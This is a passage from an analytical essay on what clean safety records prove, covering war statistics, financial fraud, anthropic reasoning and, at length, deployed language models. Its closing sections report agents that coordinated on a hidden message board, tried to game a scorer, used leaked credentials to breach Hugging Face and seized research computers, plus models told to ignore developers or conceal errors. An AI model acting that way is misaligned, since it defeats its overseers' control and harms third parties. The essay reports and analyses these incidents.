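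Pinker's two statements can both be true, and he did not claim that expected deaths had fallen. But it still makes sense to ask whether we are safer overall. If the chance of a great war has halved since 1945 while nuclear weapons have made such a war five times as deadly, the expected number of deaths has gone up. The question is hard to answer because nobody can measure either number well.

### The shadow mean and Corral's objection

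Cirillo and Taleb tried to estimate the average size of a war, including wars larger than any in the record. Their data gave a tail exponent of about 0.67 for raw death counts and 0.63 for counts scaled to the world population of 2015. An exponent below 1 would imply an infinite average, but a war cannot kill more people than are alive, and 7.2 billion were alive in 2015.

To respect this limit, they stretched the scale. If *L* is the smallest size considered, *H* the world population and *y* the number of deaths, they replaced *y* with

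*z* = *L* − *H* × ln((*H* − *y*)/(*H* − *L*))

The new quantity *z* is almost the same as *y* for wars of familiar size. Scaled to the 2015 population, the Second World War killed about 227 million people, which gives a *z* of 231 million. But a war that killed 99% of humanity would have a *z* of about 33 billion, and *z* goes to infinity as *y* approaches the whole population. Because *z* has no upper limit, they could fit a power law to it with the usual methods for extreme values. They then converted the fitted curve back into deaths and calculated the mean, which is finite.

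They call the result the shadow mean. For conflicts with at least 145,000 scaled deaths, it was 36.9 million, compared with an observed average of 17.7 million. With other thresholds, the shadow mean was between about 1.7 and 2.9 times the observed average. Because ancient death counts are unreliable, they also repeated the fit on 100,000 altered versions of the data, each leaving out up to a tenth of the large conflicts. The exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99% of these versions.

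This check gives good reason to believe the exponent, but it doesn't test the stretching formula. Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, objects that nothing in the data justifies that formula over countless others. Álvaro Corral, a physicist in Barcelona, was responding to a later paper in which Cirillo and Taleb applied the same method to epidemics. He kept their exponent of 0.617 and changed only the assumption about how the tail ends:

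| Assumption about the largest epidemics | Average deaths in epidemics that kill over 200,000 |
|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's stretching formula | 25.7 million |
| Power law that stops abruptly at the world population | 17.9 million |
| A variant of the stretching formula | 3.8 million |
| Exponential decline that sets in around 1% of the world population | 2.6 million |

The answers differ tenfold, and Corral argues that data from past epidemics cannot show which is right, because the assumptions seem to give different results only for epidemics larger than any observed. He also found that the stretching formula makes the death of nearly everyone more likely than the death of a somewhat smaller share of the population, which he considers unphysical. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, preferred their formula partly because it avoids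 an abrupt cutoff at the limit. They wrote that a formula with such a cutoff would give a higher mean, but Corral's figures show that it gives a lower one.

His objection applies equally to war. The deadliest conflict in the data relative to population, the Three Kingdoms wars in third-century China, killed about 19% of the people then alive. Yet on Cirillo and Taleb's fitted curve, wars that kill more than half of humanity account for over a third of the shadow mean. That part of the estimate comes from the formula, and we can't check it against any past war. The claim that the true average is about twice the observed one is therefore an illustration of how large the hidden part could be, not a measurement of it.

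None of this makes the observed average more trustworthy. Corral considers it ill-defined too, since it keeps growing as more data arrives, and he recommends assessing risk by other measures. His argument strengthens the case against inferring expected harm from a clean record. Anyone claiming that the expected harm is small or large needs to know what limits the largest events.

### How long would peace have to last?

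It is easier to tell whether wars have become rarer than to estimate how many deaths to expect, and Clauset tried to calculate when the record could be used to answer the easier question. He used 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. He classed the deadliest quarter as large, and each of these wars had at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars began about once every 6.2 years up to 1939 and once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

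To see whether luck could explain the difference, he simulated many histories, keeping the year each war began but drawing its size at random from the whole list. In 62% of them, at least one stretch of 64 years or more was as quiet as the period after 1940, even though the underlying risk never changed. He then extended the post-1940 pattern into the future. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Even if no large war had followed 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter.

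The 62% depends on counting a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. If large wars arrive at random at their average rate, the chance of five or fewer from 1940 to 2003 is only about 15%. The 15% is the right figure only if there was a reason to single out those years other than the quiet itself. The arrival of nuclear weapons is arguably such a reason.

With so few large wars, Clauset's test could easily miss a real change, so he concludes only that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic. He told Nautilus in an interview that a model with information about who fought, where and why might make a real change detectable sooner.

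The economist Michael Spagat thinks that information beyond the dates and sizes of wars should count now. In Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015), he imagines that in 1945 the world switched from having a war with 10 million deaths once every 100 years to having one every 500 years. Anyone who looked only at dates and sizes would need hundreds of years to notice the change. Spagat considers it far-fetched that Europe could descend into another world war, and he is willing to say so without waiting a century for confirmation.

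Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, also challenged the statistics. They measured deaths per 100,000 of the world's population, moved the dividing line from 1945 to 1950 and included civil wars. With all three adjustments, they rejected the hypothesis that nothing had changed. They also complained that Cirillo and Taleb had refused to let other researchers examine their data.

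Each of Spagat and van Weezel's changes is defensible, but all of them moved the result in the same direction. The most important was probably the adjustment for population. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so fast that dividing by it almost always produces a decline. The adjustment also implies that a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled. Spagat and van Weezel answer that deaths per person are the right measure of an average person's risk of dying in a war. The two results do not conflict, since a person's risk can fall while the expected number of deaths stays the same. Clauset's absolute numbers are more relevant for judging how much harm a catastrophe would do.

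A smaller calculation of theirs gives a better idea of how much evidence the quiet since 1945 provides. Two of the 362 wars between the start of the nineteenth century and 1945 were at least as deadly as the First World War, and none of the next 212 were. If the chance per war had stayed the same, there would have been about a 31% probability of seeing none in 212 wars. Someone who had thought "nothing has changed" and "such wars have practically ended" equally likely should therefore favour the second by about three to one. That is modest evidence, and the political changes that Pinker lists probably deserve more weight.

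Neither kind of evidence puts an upper limit on the size of the next great war. Spagat and van Weezel note that the data fit two possibilities equally well: wars of more than 5 million battle deaths became almost impossible after 1945, or nothing changed. The number of deaths to expect differs enormously between the two.

Research on how wars grow may eventually help estimate expected harm where counting past wars cannot. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied yearly battle deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. They found that a war's yearly death toll could become 10 or even 100 times larger from one year to the next, and that decreases of that size were about as likely. Repeated multiplication of this kind can turn an ordinary war into a giant one, and their models could not reproduce the largest wars without it. They also found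 that civil wars tend to calm down once they are very deadly, while wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. This helps explain how the Second World War killed 16.6 million soldiers when the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900.

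## When does even a long record mislead?

The rule of three assumes that the chance of disaster stays the same across trials, that nothing can make many trials fail together, and that whoever keeps the record would see a disaster if one happened. If any of these assumptions is false, a longer record may raise confidence without providing more evidence, as it did for Taleb's turkey.

### Conditions change

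American mortgages had a long, reassuring record before 2007. House prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s, and millions of loans had been repaid. Most of those loans had gone to people who made a sizeable down payment and proved their income. In the early 2000s lenders relaxed both requirements, partly because so few borrowers were defaulting. But defaults were low partly because prices were rising, which let a borrower who fell behind sell the house or borrow more against it. National prices then fell by about 27% between 2006 and 2012. The rating agency Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006, according to the commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

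The number of loans also made the evidence look stronger than it was. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 one-year loans every year, and each has a 5% chance of default. If defaults are independent, about 50 loans will default in a year, and more than 100 defaults is practically impossible. Now suppose the 5% is an average of 2% in ordinary years and 32% in years when prices fall nationwide, which happens one year in ten. Each loan is as risky as before, but about 320 will default in a year when prices fall. Ten years without a nationwide fall would give the bank 10,000 loans to study, but only ten observations of whether prices fall in a given year. The chance of ten such years in a row is 35%.

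Engineering standards restrict which history counts when conditions change. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, lets a manufacturer cite a component's service record as "proven in use". The component must have a narrow, clearly specified function. The record must come from the same version, used in conditions the same as or close to the new ones, and the manufacturer needs good reason to think users reported failures. If the conditions differ, the manufacturer has to show by analysis and testing that the difference doesn't matter.

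The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 shows that a change in how software is used can matter as much as a change in the software itself. The rocket's guidance system ran software that had worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. About 37 seconds after ignition, one number grew too large for the space the program allowed it, and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit had failed in the same way a moment earlier because it ran the same software.

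### Harm comes late or goes unnoticed

Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that usually appears decades after a person breathes in the fibres. About 150 people died of it in Britain in 1968, when the country's asbestos use was near its peak. In the 2010s it killed around 2,500 a year, although Britain had completed its asbestos ban in 1999.

Suppose a factory followed 10,000 new recruits for ten years and found no mesothelioma. Applied to those 100,000 worker-years, the rule of three would put the annual risk below 1 in 33,000. But if the disease takes at least 20 years to appear, no recruit was followed long enough for it to show, so the record provides no evidence about the risk. The American physician Irving Selikoff avoided this mistake in a 1964 study of 632 insulation workers who had entered the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, 45 of them had died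 of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with the 6.6 deaths predicted from ordinary death rates.

Some harm stays out of the record even after it appears. Mesothelioma is so rare in people who never met asbestos that a cluster of cases stands out, whereas a lung cancer caused by asbestos looks like one caused by smoking. A small change to the rule of three allows for both delay and poor detection. If a harm has only a probability *d* of showing up in the record by now, then *n* clean trials put the ceiling on its probability at about

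3/(*n* × *d*)

A clean record covering 10,000 people is compatible with harm to about three of them if detection is perfect, and to about 300 if only 1% of cases would have come to light so far. That share, *d*, is hard to estimate because the clean record contains no information about cases that went undetected.

### Someone produces the record on purpose

Bernard Madoff, a New York broker and former Nasdaq chairman, reported some of the steadiest returns in finance while running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (Bernard and Boyle, 2009) examined 215 months of results from Fairfield Sentry, a fund that passed its clients' money to him. The fund reported average gains of 10.59% a year up to October 2008. The S&P 500 index of large American companies averaged 9.64% a year over the same period, but its returns varied almost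 six times as much. Sherwood News counts 198 months in which Madoff's investors made money, and in the worst month they lost 0.64%.

Madoff said he bought shares, bought options that would pay out if the market fell, and covered the cost by selling options that gave away part of any large gain. This strategy limits big swings but not ordinary ups and downs. When Bernard and Boyle simulated a version of it over the same years, its returns varied more than four times as much as Madoff's. Even with the simulation's healthy average return, that much variation would have produced losses in about 80 of the 215 months, whereas Madoff's fund failed to make a gain in only 17.

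The record was therefore evidence against the strategy said to explain it. An honest fund using that strategy had almost no chance of such smooth results, while a fraudster could invent any results he liked, so each further month of smooth results made fraud more likely. One professional, whose firm had sold a similar product, told the SEC, the American markets regulator, that 3 losing months out of 87 seemed impossible with Madoff's stated methods. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* reported similar doubts among traders and money managers while the fund was still running. But the scheme survived until the financial crisis of 2008, and Bernard and Boyle thought it would probably have continued without the crisis.

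Figures that Madoff did not control could have exposed him much sooner. He claimed to have traded 78,706 options of one type on 6 January 2000. The whole market traded 421 that day, according to the Madoff Trustee's court exhibit *Split-Strike Conversion IA Business Options Volume Analysis* (2026). Outside checks of this kind would also matter for an AI model that might conceal misalignment, because such a model would help produce its own record.

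### Only survivors can look back

Taleb uses the term "silent evidence" for cases that are missing from a record because they ended badly. In *The Black Swan* he retells a story from Cicero about Diagoras, a Greek who did not believe in the gods. Someone showed him portraits of worshippers who had prayed and survived a shipwreck. Diagoras asked where the portraits were of those who had prayed and drowned.

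How much this matters depends on how the survivors entered the record. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence for the diet, because anyone who had died of a heart attack could not have been chosen. If the researcher had picked ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, the diet would look very good. Humanity's history is harder to classify. Nobody selected our species because it had survived, but if it had died out, nobody would be here to study the question.

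Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. They would find this whether catastrophes were common or rare, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and survival is no evidence either way. On this view, even if something sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few observers who existed would still look back on an unbroken past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, rely on this point to argue that the historical record makes the world look safer than it is. We could never discover, for instance, that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had struck the Earth within the last million years, because such an impact would have prevented us from existing. They call this region of unobservable disasters the anthropic shadow.

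Ćirković and colleagues illustrate the effect with a volcanic eruption so large that humanity has only a probability *Q* of surviving it. Let *P* be the probability that one occurs in a given period. Among the histories that still contain people at the end of the period, the share with an eruption is

*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 1/2 and *Q* is 1/10, this comes to 1/11, so survivors would see eruptions 5.5 times less often than they really happen. The gap grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, and the paper concludes that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly wipe us out.

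Thomas accepts the arithmetic and rejects the conclusion. Suppose that 11 periods have passed with one eruption, which people survived. The true chance per period might be 1/11, as the record suggests, or 1/2, as the correction suggests:

| Observation | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
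| Exactly one eruption, given that they survive | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

Survivors tend to have seen unusually few eruptions, which favours the higher figure. But survival is far more likely if eruptions are rare. Together the two effects leave odds of 72 to 1, the same odds someone would calculate for a coin that had landed heads once in 11 tosses. The odds match because, once the number of eruptions is known, the chance of surviving them depends only on *Q*, so survival gives no further information about *P*.

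The shadow therefore returns only if there is a good reason to ignore the fact of survival. Thomas tests this by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth's history and whose existence never depended on the Earth's survival. She can plainly count that survival as evidence. A human who knows the same history differs from her only in knowing "I am the human" instead of "I am the Martian", and Thomas sees no reason for that to change the estimate of volcanic risk.

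A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, uses two guns to show that survival carries information. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. The player should keep that gun for a second round, because it is probably the safer one. Players who always keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who always switch survive both about once in 1,000.

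Researchers still disagree about how to reason about one's own place in the world. Thomas assumes that people who know who they are should match their confidence in an event to its known chance. Some theories apply that rule earlier, to an imaginary state in which people do not yet know which person they are, and the number of people who will ever exist then affects the answer. *Against Anthropic Shadow* found that the shadow can return if there are many inhabited planets and observers compare themselves only with others at the same point in their planet's history, a choice the post describes as arbitrary. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still defends the shadow. He thinks it could shorten the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would usually still leave millions of years. Thomas seems to have the better argument, since his opponents need an unusual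 assumption to avoid his conclusion about the guns.

### A record that carries weight

Humanity's survival puts a useful limit on natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. These have not changed much over the life of our species, and extinction is not something a record could miss. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume a constant annual rate μ, so that the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*<sup>−μ*t*</sup>. They then ask which rates would have made our survival very unlikely:

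| Record | Annual risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving so long | Annual risk that gives about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years (older fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The limit applies to all natural causes combined, including any that nobody has thought of, which a list of known hazards could not do.

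Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for the anthropic shadow. A species may need a long time to develop science, in which case any species able to date its own fossils must have a long past. If developing science depends on a single chance step, correcting for this effect weakens the limits by less than a factor of two, however slow the step usually is. This is because, in a world with frequent extinctions, the few species that developed science would have done so early and would have a short past. The limits fail only if developing science takes an almost fixed time close to 200,000 years. They find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks that no correction is needed, so he also accepts the original limits.

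Evidence that depends less on our own survival supports the same conclusion. The typical human-like species in the fossil record lasted about 620,000 years, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit Earth about once every 6 million years. Some supervolcanic eruptions may occur about once every 17,000 years, more often than the limits allow, but the smaller ones probably could not kill everyone.

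These limits do not cover dangers that our ancestors did not face. They apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, so even a natural risk can exceed them if modern conditions make it worse. For example, air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that natural disease would pose a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction only if modern conditions had multiplied the old risk by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870.

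An old record can be evidence that a new technology is safe if similar events already happen in nature. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole or destroy the Earth in some other way. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause comparable collisions at least 1,000 times as often as the collider would. Tegmark and Bostrom worried that survival alone did not prove those collisions harmless, so they used the Earth's age instead. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. They concluded that such disasters strike a given place less than once in a billion years, which puts the annual risk from the collider below one in a trillion.

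Nuclear weapons have no such natural precedent. By the rule of three, the 81 years since 1945 rule out only an annual extinction risk above about 1 in 27. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 would end in human extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit on natural causes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues name biotechnology and artificial general intelligence among the later technologies whose safety cannot be inferred from the 200,000-year record.

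## What does the record of deployed language models show?

Language models have been in mass public use only since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the four years since, nobody has reported a catastrophe caused by one. Many people take this as evidence that the danger is small, and some hold it against everyone who warned of disaster.

### The case that the warnings were wrong

The accusation of crying wolf goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. The company released larger versions in stages. By November 2019 it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model, which is weak by today's standards. Similar warnings accompanied much stronger models, which were also released without disaster. In December 2024 the New York Times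 columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

OpenAI has used this experience to argue for gradual deployment. Its March 2025 post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, argued that AI improves through a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so developers can make the next one safe by learning from how people use the current one. Real users find faults that testers miss, and society gets time to adapt. The post attributed the caution over GPT-2 to an older view that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, accused the company of "rewriting history" (Fortune, 2025). He said the release was already an example of gradual deployment and a reasonable response to what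 people knew at the time.

A false alarm counts against forecasters only as far as they committed themselves to it. Someone who gave each of six releases a 5% chance of causing a disaster should expect all six to pass quietly 74% of the time. OpenAI said in 2019 that people might misuse GPT-2, not that they would. The best-known warnings of 2023, an open letter calling for a six-month pause and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, gave no dates. (Whether any outcome could refute such warnings is a separate complaint.)

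In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) makes the charge more systematically, checking predictions of extinction against the years 2023–2025. The predictions rest on a chain of reasoning, begun by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, in which a machine that can design better machines sets off an intelligence explosion and the resulting superintelligence has lethal aims. El Louadi finds no sign of sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resists correction, and argues that after sixty years this absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about near-term catastrophe.

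The record is some evidence of lower risk, but most of its sixty years should count for nothing. I. J. Good was writing about a machine that could outdo human engineers, and no such machine existed in 1965 or 1995, so the intelligence explosion could not have happened then. That leaves the three years the paper examines. If the true risk were 10% a year, there would still be a 73% chance of three quiet years. Someone who had thought a 10% risk and no risk equally likely should lower their confidence in the 10% risk from 50% to 42%. One of the paper's three absences also looks less secure now, because less than eight months after the paper's date, OpenAI's models organised themselves to break into another company.

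That break-in has not persuaded everyone that the danger is serious. *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (Gyges, 2026), written in late November 2026, addresses readers who had begun to worry that AI would end the world. Gyges wrote that "nothing very bad has happened" in the little over six months since AI became an essential tool for computer security, so "we're probably almost out of the woods". Gyges counted one big incident, in July, and said there had been none since because companies had learned to watch their models.

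Six clean months are compatible with a monthly risk of up to 39%, by the exact calculation behind the rule of three. If incidents like July's happened once a year on average, four quiet months would follow one of them 72% of the time, even if nobody had learned from it. Gyges has other reasons for calm, such as people's ability to switch the machines off, but those have to be judged separately from the quiet months. Franzen (2026) argues instead, in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it.

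The claim is strongest when it rests on how varied the use has been as well as how long it has lasted. Hundreds of millions of people have tried these models on almost anything they could think of, and many have worked hard to make them misbehave. The models are now far more capable than the ones that prompted the first warnings, and developers have fixed many of the faults users found. If ordinary use could easily lead to a catastrophe, it probably would have by now.

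### Harm so far

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a paper by OpenAI economists and academic colleagues, reports that ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, who sent 18 billion messages a week.

Some of those conversations may have contributed to deaths. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 1 December 2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, which largely allege negligence, wrongful death or a defective product. In one of them, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when his son spoke of killing himself. *From murders to suicides* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes a lawsuit by James Gates, who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan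 to kill him.

State governments have sued OpenAI too, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews their complaints, which accuse the company of calling ChatGPT safe while it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted with violence and suicide. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the alleged assistance with violence includes help with planning mass shootings. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls and its protections for teenagers. In the San Francisco cases, it argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. All of these are allegations, and it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death.

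The number of deaths that chatbots cause or prevent is even harder to determine from statistics. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 63,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million users would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect. A 1% increase or decrease would change that number by about 630, which no national death count would reveal. Lung cancers caused by asbestos were hard to detect among those caused by smoking for the same reason.

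Incident databases don't solve the problem. The largest public one, the AI Incident Database, had passed 1,000 entries by the end of 2025. It collects mostly press reports, so its total depends on what journalists cover, and it doesn't count uses, so it can't give an incident rate. It also covers every kind of automated system, and its early entries include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people and did not involve language models.

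Whether any of this amounts to a catastrophe depends on the threshold. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's safety framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No publicly known incident with a language model reaches either level. California's threshold applies to a single incident, though, so separate harms to many users could total more than 50 deaths without meeting it.

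A model can reach a capability threshold without having harmed anyone. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that some safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The experts drew that conclusion from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack vulnerable software, and had loosened its usual safeguards to see everything the models could do. The test used agents, separate copies of a model that each work on a task by taking actions on a computer. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, and OpenAI had given the agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI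 model had ever solved.

The trouble had begun two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service for installing software. Two weeks later an agent used the same service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know what it meant. In early July the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the testing resumed.

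By 8 July the agents had built a new message board. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) gives figures from outside investigators at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that 1,206 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and over 700 took part in the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to others. The impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

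The agents were trying to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the outside investigation, says that within four hours they had a trick that worked on the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. Most already had the right answers, but some had read a public description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they searched outside services for more material. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details that users had exposed online. Over the next two days agents used these and previously unknown software flaws to run their own commands on dozens of the company's servers. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and took full control of a cluster of its research computers.

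Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, ten weeks after the first note, and admitted its part the next day.

The agents had obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that Hugging Face had found no evidence of changes to the public models it hosts. The break-in added nothing to the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they had reached their answers.

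### Two readings of July

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Nate Soares, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, used the same phrase in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) and concluded that companies should stop making models smarter. One of the outside investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the breach might be the last such warning.

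Others thought the system had done its job too well. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker. Gyges likewise thinks that the models were told to hack and hacked the wrong things, "which is a reasonable mistake". Cris Thomas, a security specialist whom Muncaster quotes, said the responsibility lay with the people who lowered the guardrails and kept the test running. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that OpenAI needs to raise money and that investors take stories about dangerous models to mean the models are powerful.

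Thickstun's point is a good reason to distrust the adjectives the company used, but outsiders investigated the breach too, and Hugging Face reported it first. The agents' written reasoning is evidence against the "reasonable mistake" reading. One wrote that they were attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Another recognised that its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face and paused, until a third posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, agrees that the models had no malicious goals of their own, but he still calls them rogue because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

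The choice of word matters little for judging the safety record. A model that does serious damage while pursuing an assigned task could cause a catastrophe, and its behavior counts as misalignment if its developers never intended the means. The critics are right that the conditions were unusual. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards, set some tasks that may have had no solution, and let the agents use a huge amount of computing power. The breach is therefore poor evidence about ordinary ChatGPT conversations, though it is much better evidence about large groups of agents under pressure to succeed.

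On 16 September, OpenAI published six more reports in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises them. An unreleased model had added instructions to its own notes to ignore its developers' messages. Another had planned during training to conceal its mistakes and invent missing data. Models had twice uploaded files to the public internet without asking. In one case, the model did this so that an answer would have an online source to cite, according to *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (ABC News, 2026).

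Two days later, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May. Irregular, the firm running the test, had invented a target company whose name matched a real internet domain, and had accidentally left internet access on. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used exposed login details in the other two. It stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. According to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026), Google says the incidents did no damage and were not misalignment. That is a fair description of Gemini's conduct, which fits the "reasonable mistake" reading far better than the July breach does. Meta's models and Anthropic's Claude models had similar accidents.

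The public list of near misses gives only a minimum count. Google's incidents became public four months after they happened. In June 2026, the public record included neither these incidents nor the message board that OpenAI's agents were already using. State law did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face breach, because it fell below the reporting threshold. A member of OpenAI's staff also told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

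### What near misses add to an empty count

Nuclear regulators face a similar shortage of disasters. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied what it calls accident precursors, events such as a failed pump or a loss of power that remove some of a reactor's protection. For each one, analysts take a model of the plant and ask how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail as well. This gives the probability that the event would have ended in damage to the reactor core. If *m* precursors with probabilities *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>*m*</sub> occurred in *T* years of reactor operation, the estimated rate of core damage is

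(*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c*<sub>*m*</sub>)/*T*

Suppose a group of reactors has run for a combined 500 years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, we can conclude only that the annual risk per reactor is below about 1 in 170. If three precursors occurred in that time, with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.6% and 2%, the formula gives 1 in 18,500. The 0.6% comes from a real case. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The commission put the chance of core damage over the preceding year at about 0.6%.

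Precursors can also make the risk look worse. The first large study of them, published in 1982, covered American reactors from 1969 to 1979, which includes the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. The main safety study of the 1970s had calculated about 1 per 20,000 reactor-years from the reactors' design. The industry disputed the higher figures, but both sides could now argue about particular events.

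The same formula can be applied to language models, but nobody knows how likely a breach like July's was to become a catastrophe. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, one such breach in four years implies an annual risk of 0.025%. If it was 1 in 10, the annual risk is 2.5%. Earlier models could hardly have carried out such a breach, and counting only the past year for that reason makes both figures four times larger. Reactor analysts can narrow such a range because they know which safeguards remain and how often each one fails. There is no comparable model of what else would have had to go wrong for the Hugging Face breach to become a catastrophe.

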